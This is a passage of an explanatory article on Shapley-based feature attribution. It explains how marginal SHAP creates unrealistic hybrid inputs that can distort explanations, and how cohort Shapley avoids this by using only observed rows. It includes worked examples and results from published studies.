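# Shapley-based feature attribution without unrealistic inputs: using only observed data or weighting by plausibility

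## What does SHAP compute, and where do its unrealistic inputs come from?

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It takes the difference between that prediction and a reference level, usually the model's average prediction, and divides it among the input features (the columns of the data, such as age, income or number of missed payments). Suppose a credit model puts an applicant's risk of default at 30%, against an average of 12%. SHAP might divide the 18-point difference into 10 points for missed payments, 9 for a short credit history and −1 for income. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method, which uses a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for dividing a team's earnings among its members. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus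 and colleagues, 2026) describes Shapley values as the de facto standard for tabular data, meaning data in rows and columns.

To compute these numbers, SHAP usually runs the model on the real applicant and many made-up ones. Each made-up applicant has some of the real applicant's values and some of another person's. When features depend on one another, some of these made-up people are very strange, and a few could not exist. Researchers have proposed two broad ways to address this. One uses only observed data points. The other keeps the made-up inputs but gives less weight, or none, to the implausible ones. Both keep Shapley's arithmetic but change the numbers that go into it.

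Feature attribution is the general task of dividing one prediction among the features. It describes the model, and only indirectly the world. For example, an attribution of 10 points to missed payments means that this input moved this model's output, whether or not missed payments cause defaults. A model may rely heavily on a predictor that has no causal effect, and Mase, Owen and Seiler (2023), in *Variable importance without impossible data*, want an attribution to reveal that reliance.

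### The Shapley formula

In Shapley's setting, d players form a team, and we know the amount v(S) that each subset S of them would earn on its own. If the players join one at a time, each arrival changes the earnings by an amount that depends on who has already joined. Shapley assigns each player the average of that player's contributions over all d! orders of arrival.

For a prediction, the players are the features, and a coalition is a subset S of them. The target is the data row whose prediction we want to explain. The value function gives each coalition a number v(S), which stands for the model's output when only the target's values on S are known. We start from the empty coalition, where v(∅) is typically the average prediction, and reveal the target's values one at a time until we reach the full set N, where v(N) is the prediction itself.

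With three features there are six orders. Feature 1 comes first in two of them and last in two; in one it follows feature 2 alone, and in one it follows feature 3 alone. Its attribution is therefore one third of v({1}) − v(∅), plus one third of v({1,2,3}) − v({2,3}), plus one sixth each of v({1,2}) − v({2}) and v({1,3}) − v({3}). The same counting for any number of features turns the average over orders into a weighted sum over coalitions:

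φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over every coalition S that does not contain i

Here φᵢ is the attribution of feature i and |S| is the number of features in S. The weight is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i. Those members can be ordered in |S|! ways, and the features after i in (d − |S| − 1)! ways. Twenty features form more than a million coalitions, so software usually works from a random sample of orderings or coalitions. Sampling adds noise, but it doesn't cause the unrealistic inputs, and an exact calculation would run the model on even more of them.

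Shapley derived the formula from conditions that a fair division ought to meet, and showed that no other formula meets them all. The usual modern list has four:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to v(N) − v(∅), the whole difference that needs explaining.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition containing neither of them receive equal attributions.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any coalition receives zero.
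- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs.

(The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' entry *Shapley value* lists three axioms, with the dummy condition folded into efficiency.) The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) outlines why these axioms suffice. The argument starts with a game in which a coalition earns an amount c if it includes every member of a group T, and nothing otherwise. The dummy axiom gives zero to everyone outside T, and symmetry and efficiency split c equally within T. Every value function, once shifted so that v(∅) = 0, is a sum of such games in exactly one way, so additivity determines its attributions.

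That argument does not refer to a model. The axioms determine the attributions only after someone has chosen v(S). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) bases its critique on this gap. Papers had cited the uniqueness theorem to support several methods that gave very different answers, each unique only for its own v(S). *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) separates the axioms that link the model to the value function from those that link the value function to the attributions. Shapley's theorem covers only the second set. For example, the dummy axiom gives zero to a feature that never changes v(S). But a feature the model never uses may still change v(S), depending on the value function, and researchers disagree about whether it should.

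### Three value functions

Most models cannot run with missing values, so computing v(S) requires filling in the columns outside S. Here x denotes the target, x_S its values on the coalition, and "rest" the other columns.

Baseline Shapley fills the rest from one fixed reference input b, such as a row of zeros or an average person:

v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest)

The result depends heavily on the reference b. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two features, with the target at (1,1). Against the reference (0,0), each feature receives half the credit. Against (1,0), feature 2 receives all of it, since it is the only one that differs. Both answers are correct because they compare the target with different references.

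Marginal SHAP replaces the single reference with a whole set of background rows z and takes the average:

v(S) = average over rows z of f(x_S, z_rest)

It draws the rows without regard to x_S, so it ignores any dependence between the coalition and the other features. By additivity, the result equals the average of the baseline Shapley attributions with each row serving as b in turn, which is why Sundararajan and Najmi call it Random Baseline Shapley. Other authors call it "interventional". Because all the absent values come from the same row, they at least fit each other. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also list a variant that draws each absent feature separately, so the absent values may not fit each other either.

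Conditional SHAP respects the dependence:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]

Conditional SHAP uses the expected prediction among members of the population who share the target's values on S. If S contains "aged 17", only 17-year-olds count, whereas marginal SHAP can combine that age with the mortgage and pension of a randomly drawn adult. The two versions coincide when the features are independent but generally differ otherwise. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes a drawback of the conditional version, which is that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated for each coalition.

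All three rules appear in the original SHAP paper, as a chain of approximations. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the conditional expectation. Because this is hard to compute, they allow assuming that features are independent, which turns it into the marginal average. If the model is also assumed to be linear, each absent feature can be replaced by its mean, which is baseline Shapley with the mean as reference.

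The first of these shortcuts became the usual version. According to the SHAP software library's documentation, its method for tree-based models uses the marginal calculation whenever the user supplies background data, for which the documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 rows. Without background data, the method instead uses the number of training rows that went down each branch of the trees. Kernel SHAP, the library's method for models of any type, also fills in "missing" features from a background dataset.

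Some researchers think the shortcut, the marginal average, is better than the conditional average it replaced. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, distinguish a person's true features from the numbers typed into a program. They argue that explaining the program means asking what happens when someone sets some of its inputs by hand. This intervention leaves the other inputs at their natural joint distribution, with no conditioning, so the expected output is exactly the marginal average. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold*, disagree. They argue that splicing rows together would be justified only if all the features were independent, and that otherwise the model has to produce outputs for inputs it was never trained on. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley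 Feature Importance*, still calls the choice unsettled and holds that the two versions estimate different quantities. That seems right. The causal argument establishes what the marginal average measures, but it cannot make a model's output trustworthy on inputs unlike any in its training data.

### Hybrid inputs

A hybrid input has the target's values for the features in S and another row's values for the rest. Baseline Shapley and marginal SHAP both depend on hybrids for nearly every coalition. With ten features and 100 background rows, an exact marginal calculation covers 1,024 coalitions. The empty coalition uses the background rows unchanged, and the full coalition uses the target. Each of the other 1,022 requires 100 hybrids, for a total of 102,200. Some of these will match a real row, particularly when features take few values, but the procedure doesn't ensure this.

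Combining values from different records can produce impossible inputs. A birth date from one record and a graduation date from another may describe somebody who graduated before being born, one of several cases in *Explaining black box decisions by Shapley cohort refinement* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2020). In hospital data, a hybrid patient can have a systolic blood pressure below the diastolic, or an average blood oxygen level below the recorded minimum. Latitude from one house and longitude from another may place a home in a lake. The reference input in baseline Shapley can also be unrealistic, since the mean of a yes/no column is a fraction.

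Other hybrids are possible but improbable. In their 2023 paper, Mase and colleagues combine the youngest age of any criminal defendant with the largest number of prior arrests. A simple rule could catch a graduation before birth, but no rule sets how many arrests are too many for a teenager. They also observe that there is no reliable way to tell exactly where a distribution ends. Any method meant to remove unrealistic inputs must either choose a cutoff or work without one.

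### An example with one impossible input

An example with two yes/no features shows this. Feature 1 is "has a child at school" and feature 2 is "has children". In the population, 45% of people are (0,0), with no children, 10% are (0,1), with children who are not at school, and 45% are (1,1). Nobody is (1,0), because a person with a child at school has a child. The model f = x₁ outputs 1 for people with a child at school and 0 for everyone else, and never uses feature 2. (Mase and colleagues use a similar pair of features, "has children" and "first child is male", and the model comes from Janzing and colleagues' simplest example.) Target A is (1,1) and target B is (0,0).

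Marginal SHAP needs v(S) for four coalitions. The percentages show how often each input occurs when the absent features are drawn from the population.

| Coalition | Inputs scored for A | v(S) for A | Inputs scored for B | v(S) for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0,0) 45%, (0,1) 10%, (1,1) 45% | 0.45 | (0,0) 45%, (0,1) 10%, (1,1) 45% | 0.45 |
| {1} | (1,1) 55%, impossible (1,0) 45% | 1 | (0,0) 45%, (0,1) 55% | 0 |
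| {2} | (0,1) 55%, (1,1) 45% | 0.45 | (0,0) 55%, impossible (1,0) 45% | 0.45 |
| {1,2} | (1,1) | 1 | (0,0) | 0 |

Two features can be revealed in two orders. For A, feature 1 raises v from 0.45 to 1 in either order and feature 2 changes nothing, so the attributions are (0.55, 0). For B, feature 1 lowers v from 0.45 to 0 in either order and feature 2 again changes nothing, so the attributions are (−0.45, 0). Efficiency holds in both cases because the attributions sum to the prediction minus the average, which is 1 − 0.45 for A and 0 − 0.45 for B.

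Both answers look sensible, but they depend on the model's output for a person who cannot exist, someone with a child at school but no children. For A, this input comes from coalition {1}, which fixes "has a child at school" and takes the other feature from a random person, who is childless 45% of the time. For B, it comes from coalition {2}, which fixes "has no children" and can take "has a child at school" from someone else. The model outputs 0 on (0,0), so B's v({2}) = 0.45 comes entirely from the model's output of 1 on the impossible input. If that output were not 1, the attributions for both A and B would change, even though the predictions for real people would stay the same.

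Baseline Shapley also evaluates the model at (1,0) when it explains A with B as the reference, because the two intermediate hybrids are (1,0) and (0,1). Drawing each absent feature separately is worse, because (1,0) then appears in about 20% of draws even for the empty coalition. Conditional SHAP never uses (1,0). For A and coalition {2}, it averages only over people with children, 45 in 55 of whom have a child at school, so v({2}) is about 0.82, compared with 0.45 under marginal SHAP.

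One remedy is to score only observed rows. Mase and colleagues do this in cohort Shapley, where v(S) is the average prediction over the observed rows that resemble the target on every feature in S. Nobody has to decide whether (1,0) is realistic, because no such row is in the data. The other remedy keeps the hybrids but measures how plausible each one is, using for example a density, a distance from real data or a classifier's output, and then reduces or removes the contribution of implausible inputs. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* proposes a method of this second type, Joint Baseline Shapley. It can still compare the target with people the data set does not contain, provided that the plausibility measure can distinguish a rare person from an impossible one.

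## How much can unrealistic inputs distort an explanation?

The distortion depends on how many hybrids are unrealistic and on what the model outputs for them. Both vary widely across data sets and model types.

### How common unrealistic hybrids are

To count unrealistic inputs, Mase and colleagues, in the appendix to their 2020 paper, call an artificial input realistic if at least one real row resembles it on every feature. Categories such as sex must match exactly, and numbers such as age must differ by no more than a threshold, which the researchers varied. They made the artificial inputs by drawing each feature separately from its own column. For comparison, they applied the same test to held-out real rows, since even a real new row may not resemble any row already in the data.

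They used two standard data sets. The Titanic data cover 1,045 passengers and six features, including class, sex, age and fare. The Boston housing data cover 506 districts and 13 features, including the crime rate and the share of land zoned for large lots. These are the results at a threshold of 0.2, averaged over 100 runs:

| Data set | Artificial inputs that were realistic | Held-out real rows that were realistic |
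|---|---|---|
| Titanic | 86% | 90–96% |
| Boston housing | about 13% | over 90% |

On the Titanic data, independent sampling produced passengers almost as realistic as the real ones. For the one passenger whose marginal attributions Mase and colleagues broke down, sex and class would have remained the top two features even if all the attribution from unrealistic inputs had been reassigned. On the Boston data, about seven in eight artificial districts resembled no real district. The gap between the datasets arises partly because the Boston data has 13 features to match instead of six, and partly because it has strong patterns. For example, some districts have a high crime rate and some have a large share of big lots, but none of the 506 has both.

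The later paper by Mase and colleagues plots this pair of features before and after shuffling one column, and the shuffled points spread well away from the real ones. A second plot does the same for waist and hip measurements, where shuffling produces combinations that no person is likely to have.

The 13% figure probably overstates the problem for ordinary marginal SHAP, which builds each hybrid from only two rows, whereas the test drew all 13 values separately. The definition also wrongly classified up to a tenth of the real held-out rows as unrealistic.

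### Why the model's output there is arbitrary

Training adjusts a model to reduce its errors on the training rows. Two models that agree on those rows have the same training error, however much they disagree elsewhere. A model's output far from the data is a by-product of the model's type and of chance in training.

Frye and colleagues put this algebraically. If the features always satisfy some constraint, one can add any multiple of that constraint to the model without changing its output for any real input. In the children example from the previous section, the constraint is x₁(1 − x₂) = 0, because nobody has a child at school but no children. The original model was f = x₁. Consider a second model:

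f = x₁ − 6x₁(1 − x₂)

The extra term is zero for every real person, so everyone's score stays the same. The two models differ only at the impossible input (1,0), where the first outputs 1 and the second outputs −5. Marginal SHAP uses that input, so its value function changes as follows for target A, which is (1,1), and target B, which is (0,0).

| Coalition | A, original model | A, altered model | B, original model | B, altered model |
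|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| {1} | 1 | −1.70 | 0 | 0 |
| {2} | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | −2.25 |
| {1,2} | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

For A and coalition {1}, feature 2 comes from a random person. That person has children 55% of the time, which gives an output of 1, and has none 45% of the time, which now gives −5. The average output is 0.55 − 2.25 = −1.70. Feature 1 therefore contributes −2.15 when it comes first and 0.55 when it comes second, so its average contribution, or attribution, is −0.80. Feature 2 contributes 0 when it comes first and 2.70 when it comes second, so its attribution is 1.35.

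A's attributions change from (0.55, 0) to (−0.80, 1.35), and the same steps change B's from (−0.45, 0) to (0.90, −1.35). According to the new attributions, having a child at school lowers A's score, even though every real person with a child at school scores 1 and everyone else scores 0. Checking efficiency does not reveal the problem, because A's attributions still add up to 0.55 and B's to −0.45. Conditional SHAP never uses (1,0), so its attributions are the same for both models.

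An output of −5 is extreme for a model that otherwise produces only 0 and 1. If the output were a probability, the worst possible change would be from 1 to 0 at the impossible input, which would give A attributions of (0.325, 0.225). Bounded outputs limit the distortion, but here more than a third of the credit still moves to the wrong feature.

Someone can therefore make a biased model look fair, as *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed for both SHAP and LIME, a related explanation method. Frye and colleagues found a similar problem when they used US census data to compare two neural networks that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The networks were equally accurate and made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data, yet marginal SHAP gave sex no credit in the second network, while conditional SHAP gave similar explanations for both.

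### Extrapolation errors in trained models

This can happen without anyone tampering with the model. In *Please Stop Permuting Features*, Hooker and Mentch (2019) studied the problem in permutation importance, an older measure that shuffles one column and records how much the model's error grows. It measures a feature's importance to the whole model instead of to a single prediction, but like Shapley attribution, it runs the model on mixtures of different rows. If the data has pregnancy and gender columns, for example, shuffling either one makes the model score pregnant men as often as pregnant women.

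The researchers simulated data so that they knew each feature's true weight. The outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Features 1 to 5 all had weight 1, feature 9 had weight 1.2, and the others ranged from 0 to 1.5. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of 0.9, and the rest were independent. The researchers trained random forests (averages of many decision trees), small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, and repeated this 50 times. The forests and networks ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3 to 5, which had the same weight, and often above feature 9, which had a larger weight. When the researchers removed the correlation, all three types of model gave the correct ranking. More data eliminated the error when the correlation was weak and reduced it when the correlation was strong.

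The linear models ranked the features correctly throughout. In a purely additive model, raising a feature by one unit changes the output by the same amount whatever values the other features have, so it doesn't matter whether the combination is realistic.

Hooker and Mentch used a simpler case to show what goes wrong in a forest. Features 1 and 2 are strongly correlated, but the outcome depends only on feature 1. The real points lie along a diagonal, from low on both features to high on both. Shuffling places points in the empty corners, such as high on feature 1 and low on feature 2. A decision tree divides the space into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each, so any rectangle that covers an empty corner must stretch to the diagonal to include some rows. Depending on the tree, those rows may be high on both features or low on both. The forest averages the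 trees' predictions, so its prediction in the corner depends partly on feature 2, even though feature 2 has no effect on the outcome.

Neural networks' errors in the corners were instead closer to noise than to a consistent bias. Across 100 networks trained on such data, predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than along it.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeated the ten-feature test and confirmed only part of this. Shuffling again inflated the scores of features 1 and 2 for the forest, but the scores for their neural network, which explained about 99% of the variation in new data, stayed close to those for uncorrelated features. A network that has learned the true formula well may extrapolate correctly, at least when the formula is as simple as a weighted sum.

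Their results on the Boston housing data include a much larger distortion, this time in SHAP itself. They trained a linear regression with interaction terms, which multiply pairs of features, and it explained about 92% of the variation in the test data, the best of their three models. For house 63, the model predicted a price of 6.0, compared with an actual value of 8.8 (both in thousands of dollars), but SHAP gave the property-tax feature an attribution of 448. The hybrids used to compute that attribution included one with a predicted price of about −1,000, or minus one million dollars. Since attributions must add up to a modest total, other features have to cancel such large values, and attributions for highway access went as low as about −400 across the data.

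The interaction terms explain why this regression failed when Hooker and Mentch's linear models did not. A product of two features can become huge when a hybrid combines values that never occur together. A random forest can't produce a price of −1,000, because its predictions are averages of outcomes in the training data. Consistent with this, Borgonovo and colleagues found that extrapolation had little effect on their forest. They also judged the overall effect small for their neural network, although shuffling raised its importance score for highway access to about four times the score under a method that keeps shuffled values plausible.

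Attributions for individual predictions can still be misleading with tree-based models. Mase and colleagues used baseline Shapley to explain a boosted-tree model's predicted price for one Boston district, with the average district as the reference. The model predicted 28.38 for the target and 13.43 for the reference, and crime rate received the largest attribution. They blame a single hybrid of the target and reference, far from any real district, for which the model predicted 14.17. When they used only averages over real districts, crime rate was among the least important features. They had picked a target with some remote hybrids, but they note that many other districts have them too. The reference may also be unreliable, because 13.43 is strangely low for an average district when the mean price in the data is about 22.5. However, a nonlinear model need not predict the average price for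 the average input.

### When splicing creates the thing to be explained

Frye and colleagues tested how often marginal SHAP gives a wrong explanation when the right one is known. For each of several noise levels, they generated 10,000 points with 20 features. In 99% of the points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the outliers, the first five features were readings of the opposite value. A tree-based outlier detector classified every point correctly. The right explanation for an outlier should give the largest attributions to the first five features.

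Marginal SHAP failed on a quarter of the outliers at the lowest noise level and on two-thirds at the highest. Conditional SHAP had a far lower error rate, partly because it could sample from the exact distributions used to create the data.

The errors arise because marginal SHAP creates outliers from normal values. An outlier might have its first five features near 1 and its other 15 near 0. A coalition with only some of those 15 looks normal, since all its values are near 0. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features from a random row, and half of the time that row's values are near 1. The result mixes values near 0 and near 1, which is what makes a point an outlier in this data set. The calculation then gives credit to features that had nothing to do with the original outlier. This is close to a worst case, because the model's whole task is to detect values that don't belong together.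 The error rates shouldn't be taken as typical of, say, a credit model.

Unrealistic inputs can also distort explanations of image classifiers. When Frye and colleagues spliced handwritten digits together pixel by pixel, a network with 98% accuracy made sensible predictions only if nearly all the pixels came from the digit being explained. Most of the credit in the marginal explanations therefore came from very large coalitions.

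Hybrids can mislead even when all of them are possible. In another example, Frye and colleagues use two yes/no features, which can be thought of as severe disease and intensive treatment, with death as the outcome. The two features usually occur together. Marginal SHAP gives too much weight to the rare mismatches, and the total credit for treatment, averaged over the data, is negative. That total is meant to be the feature's share of the model's accuracy, so a negative value wrongly suggests that the model would do better without the feature. Frye and colleagues also found a large negative total in real data, for a network that estimates the age of abalone (a shellfish) from closely related weights and lengths.

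### The case for querying the model anywhere

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) repeats the defence of marginal SHAP as an intervention on the program's inputs. This defence relies on a model being a function that anyone can run on any input. On this view, the altered children model is a different program that uses feature 2, and the new attributions are right to reflect that.

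Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose of the explanation. A rejected loan applicant wants to know about the bank's model, while a biologist uses a model to learn about a disease.

For the first case, they trained a logistic regression on a large set of peer-to-peer loans to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value, then replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time in that order. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted risk much faster than the conditional one. This result was almost guaranteed, because the log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features. The marginal attribution of feature i is therefore βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), its weight times its distance from the average, which is also how much the log-odds fall when the feature is set to its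 average. The model is also additive on this scale, so unrealistic hybrids cannot distort the attributions. The experiment supports marginal SHAP for models of this kind, but is little evidence about forests or neural networks.

For the second case, Chen and colleagues took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a lasso regression, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP. Marginal SHAP improved when they switched to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its weights over correlated genes. They still consider unrealistic inputs a problem, and hope future work can re-express models in terms of independent factors, which could vary freely without creating such inputs.

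Behaviour at odd inputs can matter for debugging, because deployed models receive typing errors, faulty sensor readings and data about people unlike anyone in the training data. A predicted price of −1,000 in Borgonovo and colleagues' regression is a real fault that the model's owner would want to know about. But SHAP is a poor way to find such faults, because it averages the predictions for the hybrids and reports only the result. A user who sees an attribution of 448 for property tax has to look up the individual predictions to learn why. Listing the strangest predictions separately would be more useful, and would keep them out of the explanation of an ordinary house.

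Shuffling can still show that a feature is unimportant. Mase and colleagues (2023) call permutation importance a "one way diagnostic". If shuffling a column hardly affects accuracy, even though it creates unrealistic inputs, the model probably makes little use of that feature. A sharp drop in accuracy could mean that the feature is important or just that the model extrapolates badly. This reasoning only partly applies to SHAP, because a feature's positive and negative contributions can cancel out, which makes an attribution near zero weaker evidence that the model ignores the feature.

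## How can an attribution be computed from observed rows alone?

Cohort Shapley uses a table of real rows with one prediction for each, and constructs no new inputs. It explains the target's prediction by comparing the target with rows that resemble it. As rows are required to resemble the target on more features, fewer qualify, and their average prediction moves from the average of the whole table towards the target's own prediction. The attributions divide this change among the features.

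The user first chooses a similarity rule for each feature, such as "same sex" or "age within five years". The calculation then has four steps:

1. For each feature, mark every row as similar or not similar to the target.
2. For each coalition S, collect the rows that are similar to the target on every feature in S. These rows form the cohort C(S). They can have any values on the other features.
3. Average the predictions in the cohort: v(S) = (1/|C(S)|) × Σ f(xᵢ), summing over the rows i in C(S).
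4. Put these averages into the Shapley formula.

The empty coalition sets no conditions, so its cohort is the whole table and v(∅) is the average prediction. Adding a feature to a coalition can only remove rows from its cohort. Every cohort includes the target, since the target is similar to itself, so no cohort is empty. The full coalition often leaves only the target, and the attributions then add up to the target's prediction minus the average prediction. If other rows remain, v(N) is the average prediction over the target and those rows, which may differ a little from the target's own prediction.

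### Revealing a feature instead of changing it

Cohort Shapley adds a feature to a coalition by revealing the target's value for it, whereas marginal SHAP and baseline Shapley overwrite another row's value with the target's. For someone who has the table but knows nothing about the target, a sensible first guess at the target's prediction is the overall average. If they then learn that the target has children, they average only the people with children. A feature that moves the guess a lot receives a large attribution. Mase, Owen and Seiler (2021), in *Cohort Shapley value for algorithmic fairness*, call this changing knowledge, as opposed to changing variables.

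Cohort Shapley reveals features instead of changing them, so it measures how much we learn about a prediction from each feature, given the people in the table. It doesn't show what the model would output for a different input, so a rejected loan applicant can't use it to find out whether a higher income would have changed the decision. Mase and colleagues accept this limit, pointing out that many other changes, alone or in combination, might also have reversed a decision, and that considering all of them can bring back the implausible inputs.

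Revealing also gives a more stable answer when two columns carry the same information, such as height in centimetres and height in inches. A model may use only one of them, and the random seed used in training can affect which one. Baseline Shapley gives all the credit to the column the model uses. Cohort Shapley gives the two columns equal credit if their similarity rules match, because they then produce the same cohorts. But each column shows only part of the credit for height, and Mase and colleagues warn that this sharing can make both features look unimportant.

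### Similarity rules

Mase and colleagues describe four kinds of rule, and a user can choose a different one for each feature.

| Rule | A row is similar to the target if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | the two values are equal | same sex |
| Absolute distance | the values differ by at most a fixed amount | age within 5 years |
| Relative distance | the values differ by at most a fixed fraction of the target's value | income within 10% |
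| Bins | both values fall in the same range | both aged 25 to 45 |

Requiring identical values works well for features that are yes/no or have few categories. It works badly for precise measurements, because often no other row has exactly the target's value.

If a distance rule treats ages within five years as similar, a 35-year-old is similar to both a 30-year-old and a 40-year-old, who aren't similar to each other. When the distance is relative, similarity can also depend on which row is the target. Under a 10% rule, an income of 90,000 is similar to a target of 100,000, but if 90,000 is the target, the limit is 9,000 and 100,000 falls outside it. If the target's value is zero, only other zeros qualify. Bins avoid these problems, but they separate close values that fall on either side of a boundary, so a 44-year-old can be similar to a 26-year-old but not to a 46-year-old.

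With identity rules for every feature, cohort Shapley is the same as conditional SHAP on the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n rows in the table a probability of 1/n. The proof is short. The number of rows that match the target on S is |C(S)|, so the probability of a match is |C(S)|/n. Given a match, each of those rows has probability (1/n) ÷ (|C(S)|/n) = 1/|C(S)|, and every other row has probability zero. The expected prediction given the target's values on S is therefore the plain average over the cohort:

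E[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ] = (1/|C(S)|) × Σ f(xᵢ) = v(S)

The same argument works for bins if "has the same value" becomes "is in the same bin". It doesn't apply exactly to distance rules, because each target has its own range of similar values and no single grouping of the rows reproduces all of those ranges.

Cohort Shapley uses the table and the similarity rules instead of estimating a conditional distribution. The rules are still a modelling choice, but people can read and debate them one feature at a time.

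### The children example

The earlier example can be treated as a table of 100 people. Feature 1 is "has a child at school", the only feature the model uses, and feature 2 is "has children". The identity rule applies to both. Target A has a child at school, and target B has no children.

| Coalition | A's cohort | v(S) for A | B's cohort | v(S) for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | all 100 people | 0.45 | all 100 people | 0.45 |
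| {1} | 45 with a child at school | 1 | 55 without a child at school | 0 |
| {2} | 55 with children, 45 of them with a child at school | 0.818 | 45 without children | 0 |
| {1,2} | 45 with a child at school | 1 | 45 without children | 0 |

For A, revealing feature 1 raises the average by 0.55 if it comes first and by 0.182 if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.366. Feature 2 adds 0.368 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its attribution is 0.184. For B, whichever feature comes first lowers the average from 0.45 to 0 and the other changes nothing, so each feature's attribution is −0.225.

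Marginal SHAP gave (0.55, 0) for A and (−0.45, 0) for B. Cohort Shapley divides the same totals but gives some credit to "has children", which the model never uses. It does so because it measures how learning a feature's value changes the expected score. Learning that B has no children is enough to establish that B's score is 0, so it is as informative as learning that B has no child at school. Learning that A has children only makes a score of 1 more likely.

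Changing the model's output for the impossible person (1,0) to −5 reversed the sign of marginal SHAP's attributions for feature 1. Cohort Shapley's attributions stay the same, because nobody in the table is (1,0), so the −5 is never included in an average. For the same reason, nobody can disguise a biased model by changing its output only on inputs that aren't in the table.

This protection depends on clean data. If a clerk mistakenly added one row with (1,0), A's cohort for coalition {1} would contain 45 outputs of 1 and one of −5, and the cohort's average output would fall from 1 to 0.87. Mase and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on data cleaning to remove impossible rows.

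They also give an example with three yes/no features in which the two methods differ even more clearly. Seven of the eight combinations occur once each, and (1,1,0) is impossible. The model outputs 1 for (1,1,0) and 0 for everything else, so every observed row has a prediction of 0. Cohort Shapley gives zero to all three features. Marginal SHAP gives the target (0,0,0) attributions of about (−0.024, −0.024, 0.048), although there is no difference between the rows' predictions to explain.

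If all eight combinations occur equally often, the features are independent and the two methods agree. For the model x₁ − 2x₂ and the same target, both give (−0.5, 1, 0). Removing the row (1,1,0) changes the cohort attributions to about (−0.55, 0.95, 0.03). The third feature, which the model doesn't use, now has a small nonzero attribution because it is no longer independent of the other two.

### Attributions on real data

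In 2020, Mase and colleagues applied the method to a logistic regression that predicts survival for Titanic passengers. They required exact matches on class, sex and two counts of relatives aboard, and allowed age and fare to differ by up to a tenth of each feature's range. They then ordered the passengers by predicted survival and looked for groups with similar attributions. In one group, roughly the 400th to the 600th passenger, sex lowered the prediction and class raised it. Many of these passengers were men travelling above the lowest class. The method gave fare considerable credit for passengers with very high or very low predictions, whereas baseline Shapley gave it little.

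The same paper applies cohort Shapley to the Boston district for which baseline Shapley had ranked crime rate first. The researchers counted two districts as similar on a feature if their values differed by less than a tenth of the distance between the feature's 5th and 95th percentiles. Cohort Shapley gave the most credit to the number of rooms, the share of land zoned for large lots and the share of residents labeled "lower status" in the data set. The ranking changed partly because requiring a similar number of rooms removes many more districts from the cohort than requiring a similar crime rate, so in this case it also moves the average more.

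The credit for large lots needs a different explanation, because the model hardly uses that feature. The model does rely heavily on the feature for "lower status" residents, and districts with many large lots have few of them. Revealing the lot sizes therefore also reveals something about the residents. A reader who took these attributions as a description of the model's formula would be misled.

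### Outcomes, errors and uncertainty

Steps 1 to 4 use the model's predictions but never run the model. An outsider can therefore study a secret commercial system from a list of its past predictions, as Mase and colleagues did with COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending. The table can include features that the model never received, and it does not have to be the model's training data.

The same calculation also works with any other number recorded for each row in place of the prediction. Attributing the actual outcomes shows which features are informative about them. Attributing the residuals (actual outcome minus prediction) shows which features are associated with the model's errors. By additivity, a feature's attribution for the residual is its attribution for the outcome minus its attribution for the prediction. Marginal SHAP can't explain outcomes or residuals because hybrid people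 have no observed outcomes.

A feature with a large attribution for the residual may be one that the model uses badly. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data*, used this to examine a network that estimates how readily a molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. For the molecule with the largest error, they looked for the feature whose credit in the prediction fell furthest short of its credit in the true value. It was a chemical fragment present in only 26 of the 2,000 molecules, with attributions of 0.009 and 0.032. The network probably had too few examples to learn the fragment's effect. (With 1,024 features, they had to use an approximation to cohort Shapley.)

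Another table from the same population would give slightly different cohort averages, and so different attributions. Mase and colleagues measure this uncertainty with the Bayesian bootstrap. They give every row a random positive weight from an exponential distribution with mean 1, recompute the cohort averages with those weights, and apply the Shapley formula again. After 1,000 repetitions, the spread of each attribution measures how much it depends on which rows were in the table. An ordinary bootstrap draws rows with replacement, so in a large table it would leave out the target about 37% of the time, which could leave a cohort empty. The Bayesian bootstrap keeps every row, so it works for a single target.

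For the 100 people in the children example, A's attribution of 0.184 for "has children" has a standard error of about 0.023. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, the standard error would be about 0.002. These standard errors reflect only the sampling of rows. If the model was trained on the same table, a different sample would also have produced a different model, and reweighting the stored predictions does not account for this variation.

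### The squared version

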